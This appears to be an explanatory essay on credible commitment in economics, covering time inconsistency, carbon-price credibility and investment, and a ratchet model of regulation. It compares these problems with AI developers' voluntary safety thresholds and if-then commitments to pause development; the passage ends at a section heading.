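# Credible commitment in carbon policy and in AI developers' safety thresholds

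## What makes a promise about future conduct credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Many promises about the future do not meet that standard. For example, a government may announce a price on carbon dioxide emissions that will rise every year for ten years, hoping that power companies will build wind farms instead of coal plants, but a later parliament can cut the price. Similarly, an AI developer may announce that it will stop training a model if tests show that the model has become too dangerous, hoping that regulators, staff and the public will trust it to continue until then, but it can rewrite that policy.

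Economists have studied the credibility of government promises for decades. In *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012) explain why investors hesitate when nobody outside the government can make it keep its promises. They do not discuss AI, so anyone applying their reasoning to AI companies has to check each step again.

### The incentive to keep one's word

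The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person can make others believe a statement about what he will do later by making it true. He changes his own incentives in advance, where the other side can see it, so that keeping his word is the better choice when the time comes.

In Schelling's example, a man who values a house at $20,000 tells the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him, since the buyer would still come out ahead at $19,000. The promise becomes credible if the buyer has first made an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then bring his total cost above $21,000, which the seller can see is more than the house is worth to him. But the seller could offer the third party a modest payment to call off the bet, which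 would free the buyer to pay more. A penalty binds only as long as nobody with an interest in the matter can waive it. This is a problem for governments, because they write the laws that are supposed to bind them.

According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat burdens the person who makes it if it fails, whereas a promise does so if it succeeds. By the time a promise falls due, the other side has often done its part already, and the promiser is left only with the burden of keeping it. That is why Schelling took an interest in the "right" to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money. Without such a right, people may be unable to make a deal even when both sides want one. For example, a kidnapper may wish to free his victim, and the victim may be desperate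 to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

Schelling observed that, where courts cannot help, parties keep many agreements only because cheating once would destroy later opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. His condition therefore means that a promise is credible if the promiser would lose more than it would gain by breaking it when it falls due, and others can see this. The cost of deviation is everything the promiser would lose by departing from the announcement, whether a fine, a forfeit or the trust of people it will need again.

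A promise is more credible if others can check whether it was kept. In 1950 the American agency in charge of the Marshall Plan, the programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War, said it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a given allotment included a reward or a penalty. Schelling judged the plan implausible for that reason. Vague limits also make a promise less credible, because both sides may later find it convenient to agree that no one has crossed them.

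Schelling also recommended dividing large promises into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each is tempted to hold back once the other has paid. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and each can see whether the other is acting in good faith. A carbon price that rises every year works somewhat like this, since investors see each year whether the government keeps its word. A promise to stop training at a danger level works much less like this, because the company may keep it for years while giving up almost nothing and then face most of the sacrifice at once.

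### Time inconsistency

Schelling's inequality does not explain why anyone would gain by breaking a promise that was sensible when he made it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen without weakness or bad faith. A plan can be the best available when a government announces it but no longer the best when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unforeseen has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

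Their plainest example is a flood plain, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that a group of houses there would bring their owners a benefit of 3 million dollars, that floods would do 8 million dollars of damage to the houses without levees, and that levees would cost 5 million. The best outcome is that nobody builds, because houses plus levees leave society 2 million worse off. So the government announces that it will not pay for levees. If people believed it, they would stay away. But they can work out that once the houses are standing, the government will spend 5 million to prevent a loss of 8 million. They build, and the government pays for the levees. The government never learns anything new or stops caring about the public. It makes the right decision given that the houses exist, but the result is worse than if it had been unable to pay for levees.

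The general argument needs only two periods. Write π₁ and π₂ for the government's policy in each, x₁ and x₂ for what private people decide, and S for the welfare of society, which depends on all four. People look ahead, so their first decision depends on the policy they expect later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). When the second period arrives, x₁ is history, and the government picks the π₂ for which

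∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ irrevocably at the start would solve a different equation:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term is the effect of future policy on what people do today, multiplied by the value of that change to society. It is zero only if people's earlier decisions do not depend on the policy they expect, or if society is indifferent to the change. With a carbon price, π₂ is the future price and x₁ is today's investment in clean plants. Changing x₁ is much of the reason for announcing π₂, so the term is substantial.

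Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if, in every period, it is the best choice given past decisions and given that later choices will follow the same principle. The term can mislead, because the consistent policy is not always the best plan. In the levee example, the consistent policy is to build the levees. The better plan, no levees and no houses, is inconsistent, and a government can carry it out only if something stops it from choosing again later. This problem arises even though the policymaker in their model weighs the whole future at every step.

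A commitment device is anything that stops a government from changing its decision later, or penalizes it for doing so, such as a law, an independent agency or a contract. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, an introduction to the subject, attributes the problem to a future policymaker having both the means and the motive to break the commitment. A device can work on either. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast, which took away the means but not the motive. Central banks that publish an inflation target and report on it in public can still break their commitment, but they have less motive to because doing so would hurt them.

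### Changing one's mind for a good reason

Not every abandoned promise is a case of time inconsistency. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to their economics prize that year, states that their time-inconsistency result comes neither from a conflict of aims between government and citizens nor from a policymaker's freedom to react to unforeseen shocks. In a discussion of taxation, Kydland and Prescott also noted that the best plan becomes inconsistent even in problems with no uncertainty.

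A government might lower its carbon price because it learns that climate damage is smaller than scientists feared. It might also lower the price because the wind farms are now built and voters dislike their electricity bills, which it could have foreseen. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask whether the promiser would have been willing to write the exception into the promise at the start. Investors might accept an exception for smaller climate damage, but one that applied once they had built would remove their reason to rely on the promise.

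Outsiders find it hard to tell why a promiser has backed out, and the promiser has every reason to obscure the motive. Schelling remarked that a negotiator who retreats from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of what he had committed to. New evidence makes a very good excuse, though it may also be the real reason for the retreat.

### Carbon prices and plants that last for decades

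A carbon price makes firms pay for greenhouse gases they would otherwise emit for free. Governments either tax each tonne emitted or run an emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and lets firms trade allowances to emit at a market price. A policy's stringency is how demanding it is, measured by its price or its cap. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), governments now run 87 carbon pricing policies. These cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, about double that of a decade ago. Reuters (2026) reported that the countries with new schemes include India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam.

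Governments can also withdraw a carbon price, as Canada did when it eliminated its federal fuel charge from April 2025. That was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% that year, to $27 billion, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. This episode alone does not show whether Canada withdrew the charge because of time inconsistency, new information or a shift in politics, though the distinction may matter little to an investor who has to plan for the next withdrawal.

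Investors in clean energy are unusually exposed to such reversals. The owner of a wind farm or nuclear reactor spends most of its lifetime cost before it delivers any electricity, and then needs decades of sales to earn the money back. The owner cannot move the plant or convert it to another use, and a collapse in the carbon price would also lower what any buyer would pay for it. The owner of a gas plant is less exposed, because much of the plant's lifetime cost is fuel, which the owner can stop buying. A wind farm's return therefore depends on the carbon price over the next twenty or thirty years, and today's price is only a rough guide to it.

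Money and Banking describes a similar problem in the taxation of capital. Once firms have built plants they cannot move, a government that wants revenue is tempted to tax them, and firms that expect this may not invest. Economists call it hold-up when investors hold back because they fear the terms will worsen once they have spent the money. A cut in the carbon price has much the same effect on a wind farm's owner, though indirectly, because it makes the competing coal plant cheaper to run.

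### Safety thresholds at AI companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Twelve published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Their central element is the safety threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards or stop.

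An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a consequence. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the standard form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not. Its worked example is a model that could talk a malicious user through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The developer may release such a model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

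Unlike a ten-year carbon price path, a developer's promise about a safety threshold includes the condition under which it applies. Reaching the threshold is the event the promise was made for, so it does not excuse the developer from keeping it.

It can be hard to establish whether the event has occurred, though. The ideal test would give novices a model and ask them to build a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, and may leave a margin by acting when a model comes close to the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment paper warns that a model that seems harmless may show the capability when someone prompts it differently, and that one that seems dangerous may have memorised similar tasks. Deciding whether the condition has been met therefore takes a good deal of judgement, which outsiders have had little chance to check.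 Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks, and no standardised audits.

The Carnegie paper counts broad appeal as a strength of if-then commitments. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on one, since those who consider the danger remote expect the promise to require little beyond testing. But a company that signs because it never expects to do more than test reveals very little about what it will do if the danger arrives, so its signature adds little to the promise's credibility.

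### Promises without an enforcer

Regulators can enforce if-then commitments, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law, but in early 2026 they were still mostly voluntary. Under a voluntary commitment, the developer who makes the promise also judges whether its condition has been met, much as a government that announces a carbon price keeps the power to repeal it. Can an unenforced promise change what anyone does, and if so, can it survive competition?

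The second question is more pressing for AI companies than for governments. Governments worry that a high carbon price will drive industry abroad, but a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers directly to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Schelling's essay describes a game with this structure. Each of two players can hold back or go ahead. Both prefer that both hold back rather than both go ahead, but if one holds back, the other does best by going ahead. When they move in turn, only the second player needs to be able to bind himself, because the first can then safely hold back. When they move at the same time, both need promises that someone can enforce. Frontier developers train their models in parallel, and most of their promises to stop have no enforcer.

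## How an announced carbon price changes investment today

A carbon price promised for 2035 can affect what a power company builds this year only if the company expects to face that price. In a conceptual review rather than a formal model, Brunner and colleagues start from the premise that investors want a policy they can predict over the long term. Because a government can withdraw its commitment, investors' projects become riskier, and hold-up can follow even when the government fully intends to keep its word.

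Brunner and colleagues trace the uncertainty to three sources: strategic interaction between governments and firms, what governments may learn about climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and political volatility. A wind farm's owner may lose the same amount in each case. But a commitment device that stops a government from exploiting firms that have already invested may also stop it from responding to new evidence or an election result, even if voters want it to.

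### What a doubtful promise is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how doubt enters an investor's calculation. A company is considering a low-carbon plant that breaks even if the carbon price averages €50 a tonne over the plant's life. The government announces a price of €80. The company expects €20 if the government reneges, and it puts the probability that the government keeps its promise at p. On average, then, it expects a price of

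80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p.

The expected price reaches €50 when p is 0.5, so a company that cares only about its average return builds if it thinks the promise has at least a 50% chance of being kept. At p = 0.4, the expected price is €44 and the company does not build, even though the announced price is €30 more than it needs. The government could try to raise the expected price to €50 by announcing €95 instead. But a higher price also gives a later government more to gain by cutting it, so the company may believe the new announcement even less.

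Hermwille (2026), in *The Price of Uncertainty*, describes allowance prices in the EU's emissions trading system the same way. Traders expect a weighted average of two prices, one if allowances remain scarce and one, close to zero, if the scheme collapses politically. The weight on the first price is the scheme's political credibility. The allowance price can therefore fall when traders lose confidence in the scheme, even if the cap on emissions doesn't change.

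### Why an investor may wait

So far the company has had to build now or never. Suppose instead that it can build next year at the same cost, after an election has settled whether the price will be €80 or €20. Let p be 0.6. If the company builds now, it has a 60% chance of gaining €30 a tonne and a 40% chance of losing €30, for an average gain of €6. If it waits, it builds only if the price will be €80, so it has a 60% chance of gaining €30 and otherwise loses nothing. The average gain is then €18, or about €17 after a year's discounting at 5%. Waiting is worth nearly three times as much as building now, even though building now is profitable on average.

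The company should build at once only if

60p − 30 ≥ 30p/1.05,

which requires p to be at least 0.95. If the answer took ten years to arrive, the company would postpone its profits for much longer, and a p of 0.72 would be enough. If the answer never came, the threshold would fall back to 0.5. Investors therefore have most reason to wait when the uncertainty is about to resolve, for example shortly before an election or a scheduled review of the policy.

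Economists call this a real option, because the chance to build later has value, which the company gives up by building now. Dolls, Link and colleagues explain in *When Do Firms Invest Green?* (2026) that this value depends on two features of carbon investments. The company cannot recover its money once it has built, and a low carbon price tends to last, since a change of government or a weaker policy may set the price for years. Firms therefore pay close attention to the worst case. At an expected price of €80, the plant in the example would be completely safe only if the actual price could not be more than 37.5% lower.

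### The temptation to cut the price once firms have built

In the example, p stood for the company's doubts. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) explains that such doubts are justified because governments have several objectives, energy investments are irreversible, and a government can go back on its commitment after firms have invested. A companion paper, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003), describes how a high carbon tax induces firms to invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, the government can lower the tax to reduce energy prices, redistribute income or win votes. Firms foresee this and do not invest.

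A government is tempted to cut a high carbon tax later because it can keep much of what the tax achieved. A wind farm costs little to run, so its owner will go on selling electricity even at a price that never repays the cost of building it. Hirth's thesis on what climate policy can learn from central banking, *Governance under Time Inconsistency and Limited Credibility* (2009), describes a hypothetical deep recession in 2030 in which populist parties demand cheaper electricity and attack the windfall profits of energy companies that pay nothing for wind and sunshine. Hirth points out that investors hold back as long as they find such a scenario realistic, even if it never happens.

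It is less obvious than it looks that a government would want to lower the tax. Hirth also works through a formal version of Helm and colleagues' argument. Let W be the welfare of society, t the carbon tax and e the emissions from each unit of energy, which depend on the technology that firms choose. A government that can commit to a tax before firms invest takes account of two effects:

dW/dt = ∂W/∂t + (∂W/∂e)(de/dt).

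After firms have invested, e no longer responds to the tax and only the first term remains, the same change that Kydland and Prescott identified in their two-period problem. Welfare in this model consists of consumers' benefit from energy, the government's tax revenue and the damage from emissions. The calculations before and after investment lead to the same tax if the government values a euro of revenue as much as a euro in consumers' pockets. If it values revenue more, it gains by raising the tax after firms have invested, because they can no longer avoid it by switching to cleaner equipment, and firms that expect this increase invest too much.

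Hirth disputes this result because consumers' benefit and emissions also respond differently to a tax once firms have made investments they cannot reverse. In Hirth's model, the government is tempted to lower the tax if it cares little about revenue and a higher tax leads firms to invest more. With a standard production function, the second condition holds if a 1% rise in the price of energy reduces demand by less than 1%, which seems to be true in practice. Expecting hold-up in carbon policy therefore depends on the political judgement that governments will usually mind high energy bills more than they want the revenue. That seems plausible for most democracies, but it does not follow from the irreversibility of the investment alone.

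In an emissions trading system, a government breaks its commitment by issuing more allowances than it announced. Edenhofer, Lessmann and Tahri (2024), in *Asset pricing and the carbon beta of externalities*, modelled investors who expect this. These investors put less money into cutting emissions, for two reasons. The extra allowances lower the return, and they also tie it more closely to economic growth. The investment then pays best when investors are already well off, so they demand a higher return to compensate.

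In the same model, investors' doubts about a strict cap can be self-fulfilling. If they expect a lenient cap and invest too little, a strict one becomes very costly to enforce, and the regulator has good reason to relax it. Here the government weakens its policy because firms have *not* invested, whereas in Helm and colleagues' account it does so because they have. An investor may therefore have reason to doubt the policy whether or not others invest.

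### Whether research subsidies remove the problem

A government can encourage innovation by paying for research today instead of relying on a future carbon price. In *Carbon Taxes and Innovation without Commitment*, Golombek, Greaker and Hoel study a government that announces future policies to encourage research into clean technology. Once the technology exists, the government may have no reason to carry out those policies. The paper shows that this time inconsistency disappears if the government can subsidise research optimally now.

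The likely reason is that, without a research subsidy, a high future tax would have to both charge polluters for the damage they do and reward inventors. By the time the tax falls due, the inventors have done their work, and the government no longer needs the tax to reward them. If a subsidy has already rewarded them, the tax only has to reflect the damage, and the government will still want it to do so. The working-paper version, *Climate Policy without Commitment* (2010), concludes that an inability to commit is not a reason for larger research subsidies. If the subsidy is smaller than optimal, today's climate tax should be higher than it would be under ideal conditions.

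This is a serious objection to the idea that carbon policy must always suffer from time inconsistency, but it applies to only part of Helm and colleagues' argument. Paying inventors helps someone who designs a better turbine, but a wind farm owner who has done no research still depends on the carbon price for decades. If a later government cares more about electricity bills than climate damage, it will set the tax below the damage, however well its predecessor paid inventors.

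Governments could also subsidise the plants. A government cannot easily take back a subsidy that it pays at once, though Hirth notes that some of the money will go to inefficient technologies. Edenhofer and colleagues find that if a subsidy makes the announced cap credible again, firms respond to both the subsidy and the cap, and invest too much. An investment fund can avoid this by making its payments depend on the carbon price, but in the model there is no similarly easy correction for a subsidy that lowers the cost of the technology up front.

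Research subsidies look worse under other assumptions. *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment* assumes that the government always sets its policy at whatever level is best at the time. It finds that if the price of dirty energy does not depend on how much people use, an emissions tax does not promote green research, a cap can, and a research subsidy makes society worse off.

A subsidy promised for later years has the same commitment problem. Rezai and van der Ploeg estimate the welfare loss when a government relies on renewable energy subsidies, a second-best policy, instead of the best possible policy. The loss is 7% of initial GDP if the government can commit itself and 95% if it cannot. In their model, the world warms by 3.5°C with subsidies but no commitment, compared with 5.1°C with no climate policy.

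### New information and new governments

Investors would face risk even if no government ever exploited them. In an emissions trading system, new information can lower the price while the cap stays the same. For example, if cheaper batteries make it easier to cut emissions, firms need fewer allowances and the price falls. A company that needed €50 a tonne then loses money, even though the government has kept its promise. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that a government that binds itself gives up some ability to respond to such news.

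A new government may never have agreed with the promise it inherits, so policy can change without anyone acting in bad faith. Even a remark can worry investors. On 11 February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, told industry leaders in Antwerp that if the EU's emissions trading system was not the right instrument, Europe should be open to revising or at least postponing it. The cap had not changed, but Hermwille reports that the price of allowances and the shares of the steelmaker Salzgitter and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials fell by between 8.6% and 12.3%.

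The fall in share prices is more informative than the fall in allowance prices. Cheaper allowances reduce a heavy polluter's costs, which might raise its share price. But both companies had invested billions in cleaner production, which pays off only if their competitors have to pay for carbon. Hermwille does not separate the effect of Merz's remark from that of other news in those days, so its size is uncertain.

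*ETS-Review*, by the European policy think tank cep, argues that after one government intervention, market participants would come to expect further changes to the market whenever similar pressures arose. That would raise the cost of financing long-lived projects, even if the first intervention were brief.

### What European carbon prices reveal

Firms in the EU system can save unused allowances for later years, so today's price depends partly on how scarce they expect allowances to become. Pahle (2024), in *Is the EU ETS cap (still) credible, and what will determine credibility*, uses a formula that shows how fear of intervention affects it. Let P be the allowance price, r the ordinary rate of return, α the chance each year that the government steps in to lower the price, and A the price after it has done so. Then, as long as no intervention occurs,

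growth rate of P = r + α(1 − A/P).

Traders will hold allowances only if they expect to earn the ordinary return on average, so the price must rise faster in years without intervention to make up for the risk of a sudden fall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that r is 5%, the chance of intervention is 10% a year, and an intervention would halve the price. The price then has to rise by 10% a year instead of 5%. If traders expect an allowance to be worth €200 in fifteen years if nobody intervenes, they will pay about €45 for it today, compared with €94 if they had ruled out intervention. Pahle adds that a steeply rising price makes intervention more likely, which could reduce credibility further.

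*EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors* (Sitarz, Pahle and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to find such an effect in real prices. The EU price stayed below €10 a tonne for years, rose to €20–30 in 2019 and 2020, and reached €70–90 in 2021 and 2022. Two reforms coincided with the rise. In 2018 the EU adopted a faster decline in the cap and strengthened the Market Stability Reserve, which takes surplus allowances off the market. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a much tighter cap in its "Fit for 55" package.

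Sitarz and colleagues tested whether the smaller supply could explain the rise, using a model that calculates the cheapest way for Europe's electricity sector to invest and operate under the cap, with simpler cost curves for industry and heating. They ran one version in which firms foresee everything up to 2070 and another in which firms look only ten years ahead and revise their plans every five years. They then compared the resulting prices with the real ones under the rules in force before and after each reform.

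Actual prices were closer to the short-sighted version before 2018 but matched the farsighted version after the reforms. If firms had remained short-sighted, the tighter cap alone could not explain the rise, because most of the extra scarcity lay beyond their ten-year horizon. Sitarz and colleagues also tested whether financial investors had driven up the price. When these investors bought 5% of the auctioned allowances, roughly matching estimates of their actual holdings, the 2025 price rose by less than €10.

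Sitarz and colleagues conclude that the reforms made firms more farsighted by making the EU's long-term commitment more credible. In their account, politicians had spent a good deal of political capital on repairing the system, and firms took this as a sign that the politicians meant to keep it. The evidence that firms became more farsighted is fairly good, but the model contains no measure of credibility, so the link between credibility and foresight is an assumption. Pahle acknowledges that other factors, such as uncertainty combined with limited information, can also hold down the part of the price that reflects the distant future.

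The researchers also simulated a crisis in which firms became short-sighted again in 2025. The simulated price fell below €30, yearly investment in wind power over the following decade was only a third of the cost-minimising level, and coal plants therefore ran for longer. No such collapse happened in 2025, when the actual price averaged €74, according to Clean Energy Wire. Prices had dropped in early 2024, though, and Pahle asked later that year whether the system had returned to low credibility. He noted that gas prices, industrial output and additional supplies of allowances all pushed the price down at the time. It is therefore impossible to tell from a low price alone whether firms have lost trust or demand is weak.

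Studies of announcements partly avoid this difficulty by looking at very short periods. Bauer (2026) measures how carbon futures move in narrow daily windows around EU decisions about the future supply of allowances, when regulatory news should affect prices more than changes in the wider economy do. The Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) examines the agreement on the EU's carbon border levy, a charge on the emissions embodied in certain imports. The announcement lowered the share prices of affected firms by 1.3 percentage points on average before any payment had fallen due, so investors evidently found it at least partly credible.

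### What firms do with their money

The purpose of announcing a carbon price is to get firms to build, whereas share prices and carbon prices show what traders expect. Options on EU allowances cost more when traders expect larger price swings, and *Carbon VIX* (Fuchs, Stroebel and Terstegge, 2026) uses the prices of these options to measure uncertainty. Expected annual volatility averaged 55% between 2013 and 2022. When uncertainty rose by 4.5 percentage points, firms covered by the EU system reported investing €1.60 to €2.20 less in decarbonisation per tonne emitted, compared with an average of €18. The investment figures record completed projects once a year, so they do not show exactly when firms made their decisions.

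For a quicker measure, Fuchs and colleagues tracked the share prices of 201 companies that sell clean technology and services to other businesses. From 2018 to 2022, a rise of one percentage point in carbon price uncertainty lowered these share prices, relative to those of other firms, about as much as a €0.98 fall in the carbon price. They found no such effect between 2013 and 2017, when the carbon price averaged about €6 and gave firms little reason to invest in any case.

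In February 2026, Dolls and colleagues presented 830 German manufacturers with five hypothetical projects each, randomly varying the expected carbon price from €50 to €200 and the range around it from zero to ±100%. The researchers converted firms' ratings of their willingness to invest to a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating rose from −0.44 at €50 to +0.41 at €100 and +0.92 at €175. It fell from +1.00 when the price was certain to −0.32 when the range was widest. Firms were about as willing to invest at an expected price of €175 with the widest range as at a certain price of €50.

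Each extra percentage point of uncertainty offset the effect of about €1.40 in expected price. This is close to the stock-market figure, but the two are not strictly comparable, because this one concerns the average price over a plant's life and the stock-market figure concerns volatility over the next few months. The range was symmetrical, so greater uncertainty did not change the expected price, and a firm that cared only about its average return and had to decide at once should have ignored it. The firms' reluctance fits the argument about waiting, but the experiment cannot rule out a simple dislike of risk.

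The same firms also said how far they trusted climate policy. Those that considered it credible gave an average answer of +1.44, compared with +0.09 for those that did not. This gap is larger than the one between the lowest and highest carbon prices. Only about one in seven answers came from firms that considered the policy credible. Dolls and colleagues caution that they could not assign trust at random, so trust may not have caused the gap. Firms that like green projects may be more inclined to trust climate policy. The researchers also specified the price range each firm was asked about, so trust in the government should have made no difference if firms took those ranges at face value.

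The results on fear of reversal are closer to what the theory predicts. Firms that saw a high risk that politicians would weaken carbon pricing responded only about half as strongly to a higher price as firms that saw a low risk. Dolls and colleagues warn that this fear can be self-fulfilling, because a carbon price that firms do not trust produces little investment, which makes it look ineffective and gives its opponents a reason to repeal it.

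## How firmly a government should bind itself when it may learn more

A government that binds itself tightly to a carbon price may reassure firms that would otherwise doubt the price and hold back investment, but it cannot respond when scientists revise their estimates of climate damage. In *Optimal Commitment Under Uncertainty*, Jakob and Brunner (2014) work out how firmly such a government should commit itself, using a model they first circulated as a working paper in 2011. Firms under-invest in this model too, but because they fear that the policy will become stricter, which is almost the opposite of the reason in the previous section.

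### The model

The game has three stages. A regulator first announces e*, the amount of abatement (cuts in emissions) that it will require. The industry, acting as a single firm, then chooses how much to invest in cleaner technology, t. Finally, the regulator learns how harmful emissions really are and sets the actual level of abatement, e. If this differs from the announcement, the regulator pays a penalty of

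½θ(e − e*)².

Here θ sets the penalty for deviating. At θ = 0 the regulator can ignore its announcement without penalty, and as θ grows, even a small departure brings a large one. Because the gap is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty.

Slides from EAERE (2025), the European association of environmental economists, cite a result by Harstad and Kessler that signing a treaty makes it harder for a country to deviate from its pledges later. In this model, that means a higher θ. Countries with a severe time-inconsistency problem therefore gain more from joining, especially if the treaty covers future decisions.

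Before any penalty, the welfare of society is

W = (b + ε)e − ½ce² + te − ½kt².

Each unit of abatement has an expected benefit of b and a true benefit of b + ε, where the shock ε averages zero. The parameter c measures how quickly abatement becomes more expensive as the industry does more of it. Technology lowers the cost of every unit of abatement by t, and k measures how expensive the technology is.

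In the last stage, the regulator takes t as given and weighs welfare against the penalty. Its best choice is

e = (b + ε + t + θe*)/(c + θ).

The regulator therefore requires more abatement if emissions prove more harmful, but also if the industry has better technology. Each unit of t raises e by 1/(c + θ). The industry pays for abatement and technology but does not count the benefit to the climate, so it chooses t to minimise ½ce² − te + ½kt². Since it foresees the regulator's response, its best choice is

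t = θ(b + θe*)/[k(c + θ)² − c − 2θ].

### Why the industry avoids cheaper technology

Suppose b = 1, c = 2, k = 1 and e* = 1, with no shock. If θ = 0, the industry chooses t = 0, the regulator sets e = 0.5 and welfare is 0.25. The announcement drops out of both equations, so the regulator would get the same result by announcing nothing.

The industry invests nothing because the regulator would respond to an investment by raising e. For example, raising t to 0.1 would cost the industry 0.005 and save it 0.05 on the abatement it already does. The regulator would then raise e from 0.5 to 0.55, which would cost the industry 0.0475. The remaining saving of 0.0025 is only half of what the technology costs.

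Economists call this a ratchet effect. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), Weitzman notes that economic planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance. An enterprise that does well this year earns a higher reward but can expect a harder target next year, so it may choose to do less than it could.

Commitment weakens the ratchet. At θ = 2, each unit of technology raises required abatement by a quarter of a unit instead of half. The industry chooses t = 0.6, the regulator sets e = 0.9, and welfare rises to 0.45 before subtracting a penalty of 0.01. With a higher announced target of e* = 1.2, the industry would invest more and abatement would reach 1.02, but welfare would fall to about 0.44 because the extra abatement would cost more than it was worth. As θ grows without limit, t and e both approach 1 and welfare approaches its maximum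 of 0.5.

The ratchet therefore needs a different remedy from the one for governments that renege after firms have invested. A guaranteed minimum carbon price would reassure a wind farm's owner, but not a firm that expects its own success to bring a stricter target.

The ratchet also depends on the industry acting as one. If the industry instead consists of many firms, each too small to affect the regulator's decision, each firm takes e as given and invests until t = e/k. With the same numbers and θ = 0, the outcome is t = 1, e = 1 and welfare of 0.5, the same as under a perfectly binding promise. In this model, commitment is valuable only because the industry can influence the regulator. This seriously limits the model's relevance to carbon pricing, since an emissions trading system may cover thousands of firms. The ratchet is more plausible where a few companies dominate an industry, where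 firms coordinate through a trade association, or where the regulator sets standards plant by plant.

Sweden's rules on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, fit the last case. Regulators have revised emission standards more often and more stringently for firms that pay a tax on these emissions than for exempt firms. The tax gives a firm a reason to cut emissions below its standard, and doing so shows the regulator that the firm could meet a tighter one.

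A standard that responds to firms' progress can also encourage innovation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020) describes a model in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more firms can meet it. Such a rule can promote green technology more effectively than one that ignores how many firms can comply. This is probably because a firm that already has the technology may welcome a standard that its competitors will struggle to meet. Jakob and Brunner's model leaves out this motive because it treats the industry as a single actor.

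### What the regulator gives up by binding itself

So far, the regulator has had nothing to learn, and a higher θ has always been better. Now suppose that ε is either −1 or +1, with equal probability. Abatement then brings either no climate benefit or twice the expected benefit, and the regulator learns which only after the industry has chosen its technology. The table shows the results for four kinds of promise, before any penalty.

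| Promise | Technology | Abatement if the benefit is low | Abatement if the benefit is high | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Target of 1, partly binding (θ = 2) | 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.64 |
| Target of 1, fully binding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fully binding rule that depends on ε | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, a fully binding target is no better than no promise. Under a binding target the industry invests, but the regulator must then require the same abatement whatever it learns. Without a promise, the regulator can respond fully to the news, but the industry has no cleaner technology. Jakob and Brunner find that under uncertainty an intermediate θ does better than either extreme, and in this example the best value is close to 2. Even if society bears the penalty, which averages about 0.07, welfare is still higher than at the extremes.

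An intermediate degree of commitment is best because a small move away from either extreme loses little and gains more. An uncommitted regulator already chooses the level of abatement that best suits new information, so committing slightly loses very little, while even a weak promise gives the industry some reason to invest. Under full commitment, the industry already invests about the right amount. Loosening the promise slightly barely reduces that investment and lets the regulator respond somewhat to what it learns.

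The best value of θ depends on how much the regulator will learn. Scientists narrow the uncertainty about climate damage slowly, so a regulator may learn little in ten years. If the shock is half as large, welfare is 0.31 with no promise, 0.50 with a fully binding target and 0.52 at the best intermediate value of θ, which is now about 6. A government that expects to learn little therefore loses almost nothing by binding itself completely.

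Politics strengthens the case for commitment. Suppose the shock is again −1 or +1, but elections also move the regulator by the same amount, in a direction unrelated to climate damage. With no promise, average welfare falls from 0.50 to 0.25, because the regulator now responds to the election as strongly as to the evidence. At θ = 2, welfare falls only from 0.64 to 0.58, and a fully binding target still yields 0.50. But it is debatable whether voters' changing preferences should count as noise. If an election shows that people now value the climate differently, there is a democratic case for changing policy too.

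### Promising a rule instead of a target

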